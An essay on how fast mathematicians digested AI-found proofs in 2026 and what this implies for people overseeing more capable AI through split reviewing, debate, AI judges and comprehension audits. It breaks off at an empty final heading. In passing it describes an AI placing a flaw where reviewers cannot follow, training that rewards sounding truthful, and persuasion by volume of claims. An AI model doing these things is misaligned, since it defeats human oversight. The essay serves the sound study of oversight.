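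### A counterexample and a synthesis of known ideas

The Jacobian conjecture was about maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²). The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches areas near each point. In this example it is 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map sending (x, y) to (x, y − x²) undoes the first. According to the conjecture, every polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can be undone by another polynomial map. AI found a counterexample, and in July 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao published a digestion of it. Digestion is his word for how mathematicians explain, absorb and rebuild a proof after someone has found it.

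A counterexample of this kind is unusually easy to check because it is a single map. A person or a computer only has to calculate its determinant and find two different points that it sends to the same place. That takes some algebra but no knowledge of how anyone found the map. Understanding why such a map exists is harder, and the calculation doesn't help with it.

The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was long, and specialists had to follow its argument. The Riemann hypothesis states that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, which limits how far the number of primes up to x can differ from a known formula. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis states only that no zero has real part above some fixed number θ less than 1. The error in the formula is then at most about x to the power θ, ignoring constants and logarithms. OpenAI proved this for θ = 7/8. There are about 10³⁸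 primes below 10⁴⁰, and the error in the formula would be at most about 10³⁵ with θ = 7/8, compared with 10²⁰ with θ = 1/2.

OpenAI released this proof on 6 October. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), number theorists had worked out its argument by 19 October. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University were among those working to understand the proof, which relied in part on techniques they had pioneered.

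If one of these specialists had worked on the proof for eight hours a day on all 13 days, they would have spent about 100 hours on it. Ten years of training and research at 2,000 hours a year is 20,000 hours. On these made-up but plausible figures, a specialist could understand the proof by adding half a percent to the hours they had already studied. Someone without the training would also need most of the 20,000 hours, so this case mainly shows how quickly people can learn a new argument when they already have almost all the background knowledge.

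The case is also favourable, because mathematicians first unpacked the result that interested them most. Quanta Magazine contrasts it with other recent AI proofs, which human experts had not unpacked. OpenAI had released 377 results that day by the magazine's count. Huiberts (2026) counted 372, spread over 719 documents, in *This is normal bad work* and complained that they did not credit earlier ideas properly. Because the documents could be difficult to understand, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited volunteers on 24 October to rewrite them in *oai-math-revised*. Olah and Carter would call this research debt.

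### Using a proof without understanding it

Other work soon built on the quasi-Riemann proof. In October, *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) and *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) both lowered θ slightly, the latter from 0.875 to 0.8748867. In November, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) derived the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in a different way.

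Extending an argument, or proving its conclusion another way, used to be strong evidence that someone understood it. But according to the November paper, its author supplied the idea, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol produced the initial proof, and the author then improved it. Contributing the idea and improving the proof takes some understanding, but we can't tell how much from the finished paper.

Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) relies on OpenAI's result to narrow the range of a number that is zero exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. It states that the work did not involve examining OpenAI's proof or its Lean version.

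On 20 October Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, proposed a way to compare the various write-ups. Nine values of d, from 1 to 163, give number systems built from √−d in which numbers factorise in only one way. Kurt Heegner proved in 1952 that there is no tenth. Other methods had shown only that a tenth could not exceed some limit, in one case e⁵⁵. Each new argument should in principle yield its own limit, and a lower limit indicates a stronger argument. Finding the limit requires replacing every unspecified constant in the proof with an actual number. A person doing this by hand would have to follow the proof closely, but Tao considers the work tedious for humans and suggests giving it to AI. The results would then rank the write-ups but provide little evidence of how well their readers understood them.

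### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann proof came without a readable account. Reports of its length vary widely because they describe different documents. Torres reports that written versions of the argument, which Alpöge chose not to publish, ran to more than 250,000 pages. The available material changed almost daily.

| Date in November | What people could read | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Original Lean proof | 17.4 million lines |
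| 25 | Volunteers' consolidated Lean version | 14.6 million lines |
| 25–26 | Rewritten Lean proof | 478,591 lines |
| 25–26 | Compact edition of the rewritten proof | 112,827 lines |
| Late November | Guide that leaves 13 hypotheses unproved | 265 pages |
| End of the month | Complete written proof | nearly 700 pages |

The first three lengths come from *Pruned or Rewritten?* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026). The next two come from *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs. The last document is *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026).

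A person reading one line every ten seconds would need about 48,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work, to read the original, and about 313 hours to read the compact edition. These figures are a poor guide to how long the argument takes to understand, because a formal proof has to spell out steps that a specialist would skip and background results that a journal article only cites. Fukui notes that in September Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in more than 13 million lines. The human proof filled one issue of a journal in 1995, and number theorists have understood it for three decades.

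Takamatsu and colleagues investigated how the Riemann proof became so much shorter. They found that deleting every definition and theorem that the main results did not need would have shortened those parts of the volunteers' version by only 2.8%. In the rewritten proof, which Sernau produced with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, only 47 of 26,018 definitions and theorems had a match in the volunteers' version. Almost everything in the longer version was therefore used, but a much shorter proof was possible. Someone who spent the first five days studying the original would have been reading text that was about to be replaced, although many of its ideas may have survived under other names.

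At first, mathematicians understood the rewritten version no better. According to its documentation, "No mathematician has read it through", and it had passed only machine checks.

### What people could say after ten days

On the day of the release, Tao could say only that the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He expected mathematicians to need some time to digest it. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said the proof drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

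Alpöge's accompanying note contained another helpful clue, that the proof descends from a method of Sergei Stepanov's. In its simplest form, Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number N of solutions to an equation. The mathematician builds a polynomial of degree D that is zero m times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros counted in this way, so mN ≤ D, and N is at most D/m. For a given D, a larger m gives a tighter limit.

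Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero m times over. The proof imitates it with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. In Liu's version, the number of steps is the square root of x, rounded up to a power of two, so x = 1,000,000 gives 1,024 steps. The proof then finds upper and lower limits for a single quantity that depends on the primes up to x. These limits keep the error in a weighted count of primes so small that no zero can have a real part above 1/2.

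Anyone who has followed the last two paragraphs can restate the plan and answer a few questions about it. That is a kind of partial understanding, and it took minutes. But these readers couldn't tell if the square root had been changed to a cube root or if one of the limits was wrong, so they would do no better than chance on a discrimination task.

Liu's paper explains the whole argument in ordinary mathematical prose and cites published results instead of the Lean code. It came out about ten days after the release. By the time it appeared, Liu and AxiomMath had also each written a paper that used the same method on a wider class of functions. This was much faster than early commentators had expected. Scott Aaronson, for instance, had expected distilling the ideas to take years.

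A complete written account doesn't prove that anyone has understood the argument. Liu acknowledges help from OpenAI and Anthropic models with drafting, reasoning and auditing, and thanks one person for pointing out an error. Lean's certificate applies to the code, so mathematicians have to check the nearly 700 pages separately. They were eager to learn about the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it.

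### Tao's stages

In August, before either Riemann result, *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divided solving a problem into five stages. Someone generates a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest and accept it. In the last stage, which Tao calls canonicalization, the result becomes part of the standard theory of its field, and textbooks present it in its natural generality with the right proof instead of the first one.

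AI has sped up the first two stages the most, and Tao predicts a backlog of proofs waiting for the later ones. He gives several reasons why digestion is slow. AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and new ones only briefly. AI tools reveal little about the false starts that led to a proof, which human authors can describe. Acceptance depends on people other than the authors, and canonicalization requires broad agreement across a field.

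He also thinks that a proof can be too polished. Human authors tend to leave signs of difficulty, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. As a young man he struggled through Jean Bourgain's papers, and he says this taught him how Bourgain thought. McNamara's finding that knowledgeable readers learned more from a biology text with gaps is consistent with his view, though her texts were far easier than mathematical proofs.

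Tao's essay draws on experience and contains no timings. The Riemann proof was verified in a day and had a written explanation within ten days, so explanation may be speeding up too. The later stages have barely begun, and two weeks is too short a period to show how long they will take.

Someone who only has to judge a proof may not need to wait for mathematicians to canonicalize its ideas, but canonicalization makes the next proof easier to understand. Dunn could call the ideas behind the quasi-Riemann proof well known because mathematicians had already spent years digesting them. The 13 days do not include that earlier work.

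### Is an unintelligible proof still a proof?

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a genuine proof must be both logical and intelligible. A logical proof is a valid derivation that a machine can check, and an intelligible proof gives people ideas that they can grasp, pass on and use. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write an enormously complicated derivation without first grasping its main ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof that is not intelligible.

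De Toffoli and Duede accept that a Lean proof secures certainty, and regard it as an important contribution. They think an insightful argument that doesn't establish its conclusion is at least as serious a failure as a proof that gives certainty without insight. Their first article was about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, and *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* extends their case to Alpöge's result.

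Some mathematicians shared their discomfort. Brian Conrad told the New York Times it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. The number theorist Persiflage (2026) disagrees in a blog post, *Initial Thoughts on RH*. The post argues that Conrad's view belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and that the alternative to releasing this proof would have been to throw it away. It compares Alpöge to someone who found a book in a vast library and took it off the shelf, so that everyone can now try to read it.

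Another objection, from a commenter on the post, is that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though nobody understands the whole proof, which runs to hundreds of articles by about a hundred people. The comparison with AI proofs is imperfect, because the author of each article presumably understood that article. But it does show that mathematicians have long accepted theorems whose proofs are understood only in parts, by different people.

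Part of this dispute is about the word "proof". Both sides agree that the theorem is true and that people should try to understand why. Under the definition that De Toffoli and Duede propose, the same text could become a proof once enough people had learned to read it, so they would have to say how many people, and how much each must understand. If they mean that a solution is worth much more when people understand it, few of their critics would object.

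### The abc conjecture

Mathematicians can also be slow to understand proofs found by people. The abc conjecture is about whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c. In 5 + 27 = 32, the primes that divide the three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, which is less than c. The conjecture says that, for any fixed power above 1, only finitely many such sums have a c larger than this product raised to that power.

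Fukui recounts the dispute over a proof that Shinichi Mochizuki claimed in four papers he posted in 2012. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap at a step called Corollary 3.12 and said that no small change could repair it. Mochizuki rejected their reading. In 2021 his institute's journal, of which he is chief editor, published the papers after a committee that excluded him approved them. The mathematical community has still not accepted the proof.

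Mochizuki wrote the argument himself and was available to answer questions, so a human author is not enough to make a proof easy to understand. His papers also rely on a large theory he developed, which others had to learn from scratch.

Another possibility is that the gap is real. In that case more study of Corollary 3.12 could not have helped, because there was no valid argument to understand. A reader who has been stuck for a year can't easily tell a hard proof from a broken one. Lean removes this doubt about the Riemann proof. Certification doesn't itself help anyone understand the proof, but a reader who gets stuck in the Lean code knows that the step is valid and that more study could help.

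### Why some proofs took less time

| Case | What people had to study | Ingredients | State of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | One polynomial map | Checkable by calculation | Tao published a digestion |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Paper and Lean proof | Known ideas, some from its own readers | Specialists explained it within 13 days |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17.4 million lines of Lean | Known results from many areas | Full written account in about 10 days, not yet absorbed |
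| abc conjecture | Four papers | Largely a new theory | Experts still divided after more than a decade |

Mathematicians seem to understand a proof more quickly when it uses known ideas, since the only case with a largely new theory is also the one that remains unresolved. But known ideas don't guarantee quick understanding, because an idea well known in a field can still be new to almost all of a proof's readers. Liu, for example, also relies entirely on published results, but few people, if any, know all of them.

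The Jacobian counterexample was easier to check because it was short, and some readers of the quasi-Riemann proof had invented techniques it used. Similar advantages helped with an earlier AI-assisted result about fluids. In September, Tao (2026) wrote that one of its authors, Tristan Buckmaster, had explained some of the key ideas to him over the phone. The proof followed an approach that other mathematicians had developed, and its authors had already spent weeks reworking it. Tao could then summarise the strategy in a paragraph, but few people would have learned as much from the same call.

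We have too few cases to separate these influences or say which matters most, and none involved outsiders who had only a few hours to study the proof. Even a specialist can lack the right background. Alpöge had guided Claude through months of work on the Riemann hypothesis, but Fukui reports that Alpöge released the proof before mastering the large body of mathematics around it.

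## What does the answer mean for people overseeing AI more capable than themselves?

Mathematicians can take years over the Riemann proof because no urgent decision depends on how soon they understand it. People who have to approve an AI system's research, code or plans usually have less time, and it may be a small fraction of what full understanding would take. The shape of the comprehension curve then determines how they should use that time and whether a review is worth doing.

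### Five reviewers and one flaw

Suppose an AI system proposes a plan that takes 1,000 hours to understand fully. The plan has one flaw, at a random step, and any reviewer who understands that step notices the flaw. A reviewer who studies the plan for 100 hours understands 39% of the steps on the early-gains curve and under 1% on the S-shaped curve. If five reviewers each independently understand the flawed step with probability p, the chance that at least one notices the flaw is 1 − (1 − p)⁵.

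| Who reviews the plan | Chance of catching the flaw, early gains | Chance, S-shaped |
|---|---|---|
| One person for 100 hours | 39% | under 1% |
| Five people for 100 hours each | 92% | 3% |
| One person for 500 hours | 92% | 50% |

The last two rows use the same total number of hours. If gains come early, an organisation can split those hours among five people and lose nothing. If learning follows the S-shaped curve, splitting them wastes nearly all the effort, and it would take about 370 people with 100 hours each to reach 92%, so the organisation should instead train a few people for a long time.

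The curve also determines how much the reviewers' approval should reduce concern about a plan. If half of all such plans contain a flaw and the five reviewers find none in this one, the chance that it is flawed falls from 50% to 8% with early gains, but only to 49% with the S-shaped curve.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that reviewers never object to a sound step and that one person who sees the flaw can convince the rest. If the five instead voted, and anyone who didn't understand the step guessed, the majority would reject a flawed plan 83% of the time with early gains.

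### Which steps are cheap

The 92% depends heavily on the reviewers grasping different steps. Suppose each reviewer grasps 79% of the easier half of the steps in 100 hours, and nobody grasps any of the harder half. Each reviewer still understands 39% of the plan. Together, the five will almost certainly cover any given easy step, but they will miss every flaw in the hard half. Their chance of catching a flaw at a random step is 50%, and adding more reviewers would not raise it.

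If the flaw is always in the hard half, the overseers have no chance of catching it. An AI system trying to get a flaw past them would put it there, and training could have a similar effect even if the system had no such aim. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if people can't tell true answers from false ones, training a model on their approval teaches it to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

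An organisation could instead give each reviewer a different part of the plan. If a fifth of the plan took a fifth of the time to learn, each person could spend 100 hours on a part that takes 200 hours to understand fully. The chance of catching the flaw would still be 92% if the gains come early, but it would rise from 3% to 50% on the S-shaped curve. This works only if people can learn the parts separately. If every part requires the same 500 hours of background knowledge, all five reviewers will run out of time before they reach the plan.

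Doctors already divide knowledge this way. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can rule out heart disease. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different specialty. For each question, they pick one specialist at random and ask only whether the answer lies in that person's field.

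If an AI system chooses among K options and avoids the one a specialist has ruled out in a share q of cases, its accuracy is (K − 1)q − (K − 2). With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time is right 70% of the time. This indirect estimate needs almost four times as many questions to be as precise as one based on full answers.

The method shows how often a system is right, but not whether to trust a particular answer. Partial understanding of the whole question is enough here because specialists have already spent years on each part, so the method still requires full training in each field.

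### Can people follow superhuman strategies?

The calculations so far assume that people could eventually understand the plan. Writers on AI disagree about whether this will remain true of plans made by machines far more capable than people. Chess gives some grounds for hope, since strong players can follow much of what superhuman programs do. Many practical tasks also limit how strange a good solution can be. For example, a city design is good only if residents can find their way around.

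Sceptics can also point to chess, where computers have worked out perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left by checking every possibility. A forced win may take 50 moves, and there may be no explanation for those moves shorter than the search itself. But nobody can check every possible drug or machine, so an AI system that succeeds at designing them has to rely on more general patterns. People may or may not be able to learn these patterns. A treatment for ageing, for example, could consist of hundreds of interventions that work only in combination, and people can hold only a few interacting parts in mind at once.

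Another argument is an analogy with people of the past. Someone from the 16th century could probably learn how a nuclear bomb works from textbooks and a patient teacher, though not from a day's visit to a nuclear plant. If the inventions of future AI are like this, people could eventually understand them, provided the AI was willing to teach.

This argument is about how much people can eventually understand, but a reviewer with 100 hours needs to know how much they can understand in that time. For that reviewer, a plan that takes 50,000 hours to understand is hardly different from one nobody could ever understand. Grandmasters have learned some of AlphaZero's ideas, which is evidence that people can at least partly follow a machine's strategy, but few reviewers will know their subject as well as a grandmaster knows chess.

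### How much understanding an hour buys

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they could not reliably judge unaided. Some researchers think the main purpose of these methods is to save time. They think people could understand almost any single action of an AI system given enough time, but the system takes far too many actions for people to study each one. On this view, a good method catches more flaws per hour of human work.

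Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, likewise expect AI to produce more work than humans can oversee long before it produces work that experts can't understand. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

The shape of the curve also affects how reviewers should divide their time. Suppose an AI system makes 400 changes to a company's software in a week, each change takes ten hours to understand fully, and the reviewers have 400 hours in total. Suppose also that the two curves keep their shapes, with every number of hours divided by 100. If the reviewers spend an hour on each change, they catch 39% of the flaws on the curve with early gains and under 1% on the S-shaped curve. If they pick 40 changes at random and spend ten hours on each, they catch about 10%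 on either curve.

If the gains come early, reviewers should look briefly at everything. If the gains follow the S-shaped curve, reviewers should study a small sample thoroughly and accept that most flaws will get through. From that sample, they could at least estimate how common flaws are and stop the system if there were too many.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* models skill at oversight as a function of the overseer's general ability, rather than of hours spent. Skill is flat at low ability, then rises in a straight line to a second plateau. On the lower plateau, a somewhat more capable overseer is no better at the task, much as a reviewer on an S-shaped learning curve improves little in the early hours. The framework was designed for AI systems that supervise stronger ones, so it doesn't show where people would fall in the model.

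### Doing without understanding

People may not need to understand a plan if they can check its results. Anyone can see whether a robot has found its way out of a maze, and the program Lean can check a proof that nobody has read. But a test of results covers only what someone thought to test. Software can pass all its tests and still contain a hidden weakness that lets an attacker in. Some results also arrive too late, as when a drug causes harm after 20 years or a failed plan can't be undone.

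Another possibility is to have one AI system check another. Some people at the leading companies already do this. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, writing under the pseudonym roon, who said that staff had no real choice but to ask another copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first had produced. He said people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. The second system might share the first's blind spots, like the five reviewers who all miss the same half of the plan.

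Debate is an attempt to make AI checkers more trustworthy. Two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Supporters of debate hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that the honest side usually wins even if the judge could not have found the answer alone.

### Why a debate might need only 23 bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate a judge would have to read in ideal conditions. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation. Her opponent, Bob, points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation has m steps, the judge reads at most log₂ m + 3 bits. The log₂ m bits identify Bob's step, and the other three are Alice's result for that step and its two inputs.

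For a million steps, that comes to about 23 bits, and doubling the calculation's length adds only one more bit. The five reviewers in the earlier example had to spread their time over the whole plan because they didn't know where the flaw was. If Bob is reliable, one reviewer could spend all 100 hours on a single step.

The theory assumes that Bob always finds the error and that the judge can check any step in isolation. Each step in the proof is a simple logical operation on two inputs, which is easy to check, but judging a disputed step in a medical argument might require years of background knowledge. A real debater may also suspect that a long argument is wrong without being able to say where. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between language models would need so few checks. They also measure how many bits the judge reads, not how long the judge needs to understand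 them.

### Debates with human judges

In the first experiments, the judges lacked information more than skill. Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about science-fiction stories the judges had not read. The debaters, mostly students from New York University's debating team, could read the story and show the judge short quotations from it. After hearing a debate, judges picked the right one of two answers 84% of the time. When they heard from only one adviser, who defended the wrong answer in half the cases, they were right 74% of the time.

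Some of the remaining errors seemed avoidable. The judge ended the debate too soon in 33% of the mistaken verdicts, and the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46%. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than a single adviser.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with AI debaters on the same kind of question. When they selected the most persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate after debates but less accurate after hearing a single adviser, which suggests that a persuasive liar does less harm when someone equally persuasive can reply.

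*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the situation of someone who lacks background knowledge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. The five experiments had 507 participants, about half of whom started with a false general belief about the topic.

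| Experiment | Maximum or typical length | Before or without help | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | About 1,000 words | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 900 words | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | 600 words for debates | 41% before the debate | 49% | 58% |

The judges' 88% is close to the score of people who had read the whole story, which was at least 89%. The judges got most of what they needed from a transcript about a fifth as long as the story. They gained this partial understanding with little reading, but the case is unusual because anyone who can read a story can understand a quotation from it, so the judges lacked only a few passages.

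Carro's judges had no such shortcut, and they did much worse. Their 58% represents 53 right answers from 92 people, which is only 15% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. A group that guessed would do at least that well about one time in eleven, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that the judges ended up doing better than chance. The rise from 41% was statistically significant, so the debates did help to correct false beliefs. The difference between the final scores after a debate and after a single adviser could be due to luck.

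Combining the judges' verdicts helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% afterwards. Letting people discuss the question after the debate added nothing. About a quarter of the judges were at least 85% confident after the debate, and they were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same analysis. Someone in charge of many reviewers could act on the confident verdicts and send the other cases to specialists.

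None of these experiments varied how long the judges studied the subject. A 600-word debate takes about three minutes to read, and nobody taught the judges any biology or engineering first. The scores therefore cover only the very start of the comprehension curve, and we can't tell whether a judge with ten hours of background reading would get 60% right or 90%.

### AI judges

If people have too little time to judge debates, weaker AI systems could do it for them. Carro and colleagues tested several older models as judges, with mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could have been chance.

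In the same study, panels of AI judges were given opposing beliefs about a topic and discussed each debate. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 9% of the time. In panels of different models, they abandoned a correct answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time. The value of a second reviewer therefore depends on how different it is from the first, for AI as well as people, and a company that checks a model with another copy of the same model gets the less useful kind of panel.

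### When the AI is usually right

In the debate experiments, the single adviser defended a wrong answer half the time, so trusting the adviser was no better than guessing. Real AI systems are usually right, which makes it much harder for a person to improve on them.

An early test seemed to show that people could oversee AI more capable than themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposed experiments on tasks that specialists can do but unaided non-experts and the AI can't. Non-experts work with the model, and their answers are checked against the specialists'. In the trial run, people who could talk to a model answered more questions correctly than people or the model did alone.

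Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and found a less encouraging explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy combines the person's knowledge with the model's, but it doesn't require the person to judge an argument. It will also help less as models become able to answer more of the questions people can.

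Recchia and colleagues then chose subjects that few people know. In their first study, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, talked to a language model for as long as they liked, and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

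Participants spent about seven minutes on each question, and their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. When the model was wrong, they were right in 72 of 192 cases (38%), which is worse than guessing. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants had noticed contradictions in the model's responses or pieced the answer together from them, so some participants could find errors in a subject they didn't know.

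The published totals imply that participants also rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. If both rates stayed the same while the model improved to 99% accuracy, then out of 10,000 answers, people would reject 38 of the 100 wrong ones and about 1,800 of the 9,900 right ones. Only 2% of their objections would be justified, and their final accuracy would be about 82%. Partial understanding that is nearly good enough to supervise a mediocre model would therefore do more harm than good with this one, unless a specialist could sort through the objections.

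Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This did not significantly raise their overall accuracy, but they did better when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. It fits the idea behind debate, since an argument for the other side gives people a reason to doubt an answer they would otherwise accept.

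The second study gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, along with its reasons, and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could investigate to check each answer. The model's answers were again right 75% of the time.

| Group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Saw the model's answer | 74% |
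| Saw the answer and the list of questions | 73% |
| Saw neither (ten people) | 73% |
| Accepting every answer from the model | 75% |

The list of questions didn't help, perhaps because experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to be useful. The participants' research made them more confident in the model's answer on average, even when it was wrong. They may have taken each detail they confirmed as support for the conclusion.

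The ten people who worked without AI are the most relevant to partial understanding. People in these studies could answer the questions only slightly better than chance beforehand. If the ten started at the same level, 20 minutes of research took them almost half the way from guessing to a perfect score. Two of them got 88% and 90% right, more than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers, while two others got 50% and 58%.

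Some people therefore gained a partial understanding quickly on some questions. But many questions depended on one fact or rule that a person could look up, such as whether a Lojban word means "cry" or "scream". In a long argument, a reviewer would need to know which of a hundred facts to look up and how they fit together. Everyone also had the same 20 minutes, so the study provides no evidence of how much more people would understand with a second or a tenth hour.

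### Persuasion without understanding

An overseer who learns about a plan from the AI that proposed it may be convinced without understanding the plan any better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI can change people's minds. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders, who included four world debating champions. The main topics were British political issues.

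The AI systems shifted opinions by about 4.6 percentage points more than the elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours each. In another experiment, AI persuasion increased the average amount people gave to charity from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to have come mainly from the number of claims the AI made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which leaves about 23 seconds per claim. When the researchers had the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it made about 12 checkable claims, and its advantage disappeared.

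People couldn't tell which claims were true. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. This is a large-scale example of people feeling they understand when they don't, in conditions where nobody had time to check.

Knowing more about the issue seems to have offered some protection. The AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The difference is modest, and other traits of knowledgeable people might explain it. The effect of AI also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later. But later fading does little to help someone who has to approve a plan on the day they hear about it.

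The experiments don't show that AI could talk a careful overseer into accepting a flawed plan. They tested political opinions, which have no correct answers to check against, the participants had no duty to look for errors, and no second AI challenged the first one's claims. But the results suggest that, as a precaution, an overseer could limit how much an AI system writes, or ask for one claim at a time, and use the time saved to check more of the output.

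### Examining the overseers

If overseers can't tell how much they have understood, someone else could test them. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which an independent examiner picks a piece of AI-assisted research and questions the people responsible for it, who must answer without help from AI, much like a doctoral oral exam. If they fail, work on that part stops until they can show they understand it, and a team that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything.

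The team needs a deep understanding of how the work was designed, how the code behaves and what process produced it, but only a good familiarity with the main findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field already knows. Each key aspect needs only one team member who understands it, so the audit tests whether several people's partial understanding adds up to a full account.

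Bodkin and colleagues build on a 2026 hypothesis by Lin and colleagues that human oversight is meaningless below some threshold of understanding. Audits would need a pass mark whether or not this threshold exists. If it exists, the pass mark has to be above it. If understanding instead becomes useful gradually, any pass mark is a compromise between safety and speed.

Some evidence suggests that many teams would struggle to pass an audit. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI were later worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding errors, and on average they didn't save a significant amount of time. Developers who know they may face an audit might study the AI's work more closely, which would restore some of that understanding but reduce the time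 AI saves.

An oral examination is a good way to expose people who only think they understand, because they have to explain the work. It is less likely to show whether they would catch a flaw. A team could explain very well what the code is supposed to do and still miss the one line where the AI did something else.

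## How would we test it?

To set a sensible pass mark for overseers, we first need to measure how much people understand after a given number of hours, and whether that is enough to catch a flawed argument. People have already proposed or tried parts of this experiment, several of them using chess. Mathematics educators have built tests that could supply many of the questions.

### The case for studying judges

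Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that plans to supervise AI through human judgment depend on facts about people that machine-learning research can't settle. They focused on debate between two AI systems and suggested that it magnifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. If so, debate should work for judges above some level of ability and fail for those below it. They called this threshold "only intuition" and added that the range between success and failure could be very wide, or that the threshold could vary by question.

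They also listed conditions for a useful experiment. The researchers must know the right answer, the wrong answer must be plausible, and the judge must be able to check some of the facts. Nothing irrelevant, such as tone of voice, should reveal who is lying. These conditions are hard to meet together because questions with known answers are often too easy.

Their own trials were informal. In one debate about theoretical computer science, the layperson present misunderstood the question and picked the liar. In a second debate, on another question, the judge could interrupt throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest debater. Being able to ask questions may have helped, but two debates are too few to establish that.

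*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute that builds on this work, calls for small trials with human judges. The institute asks whether giving judges more time to reflect helps, given that slower judges produce fewer judgments. Neither document describes an experiment that varies how long judges study a subject beforehand.

### Chess advisers who might be lying

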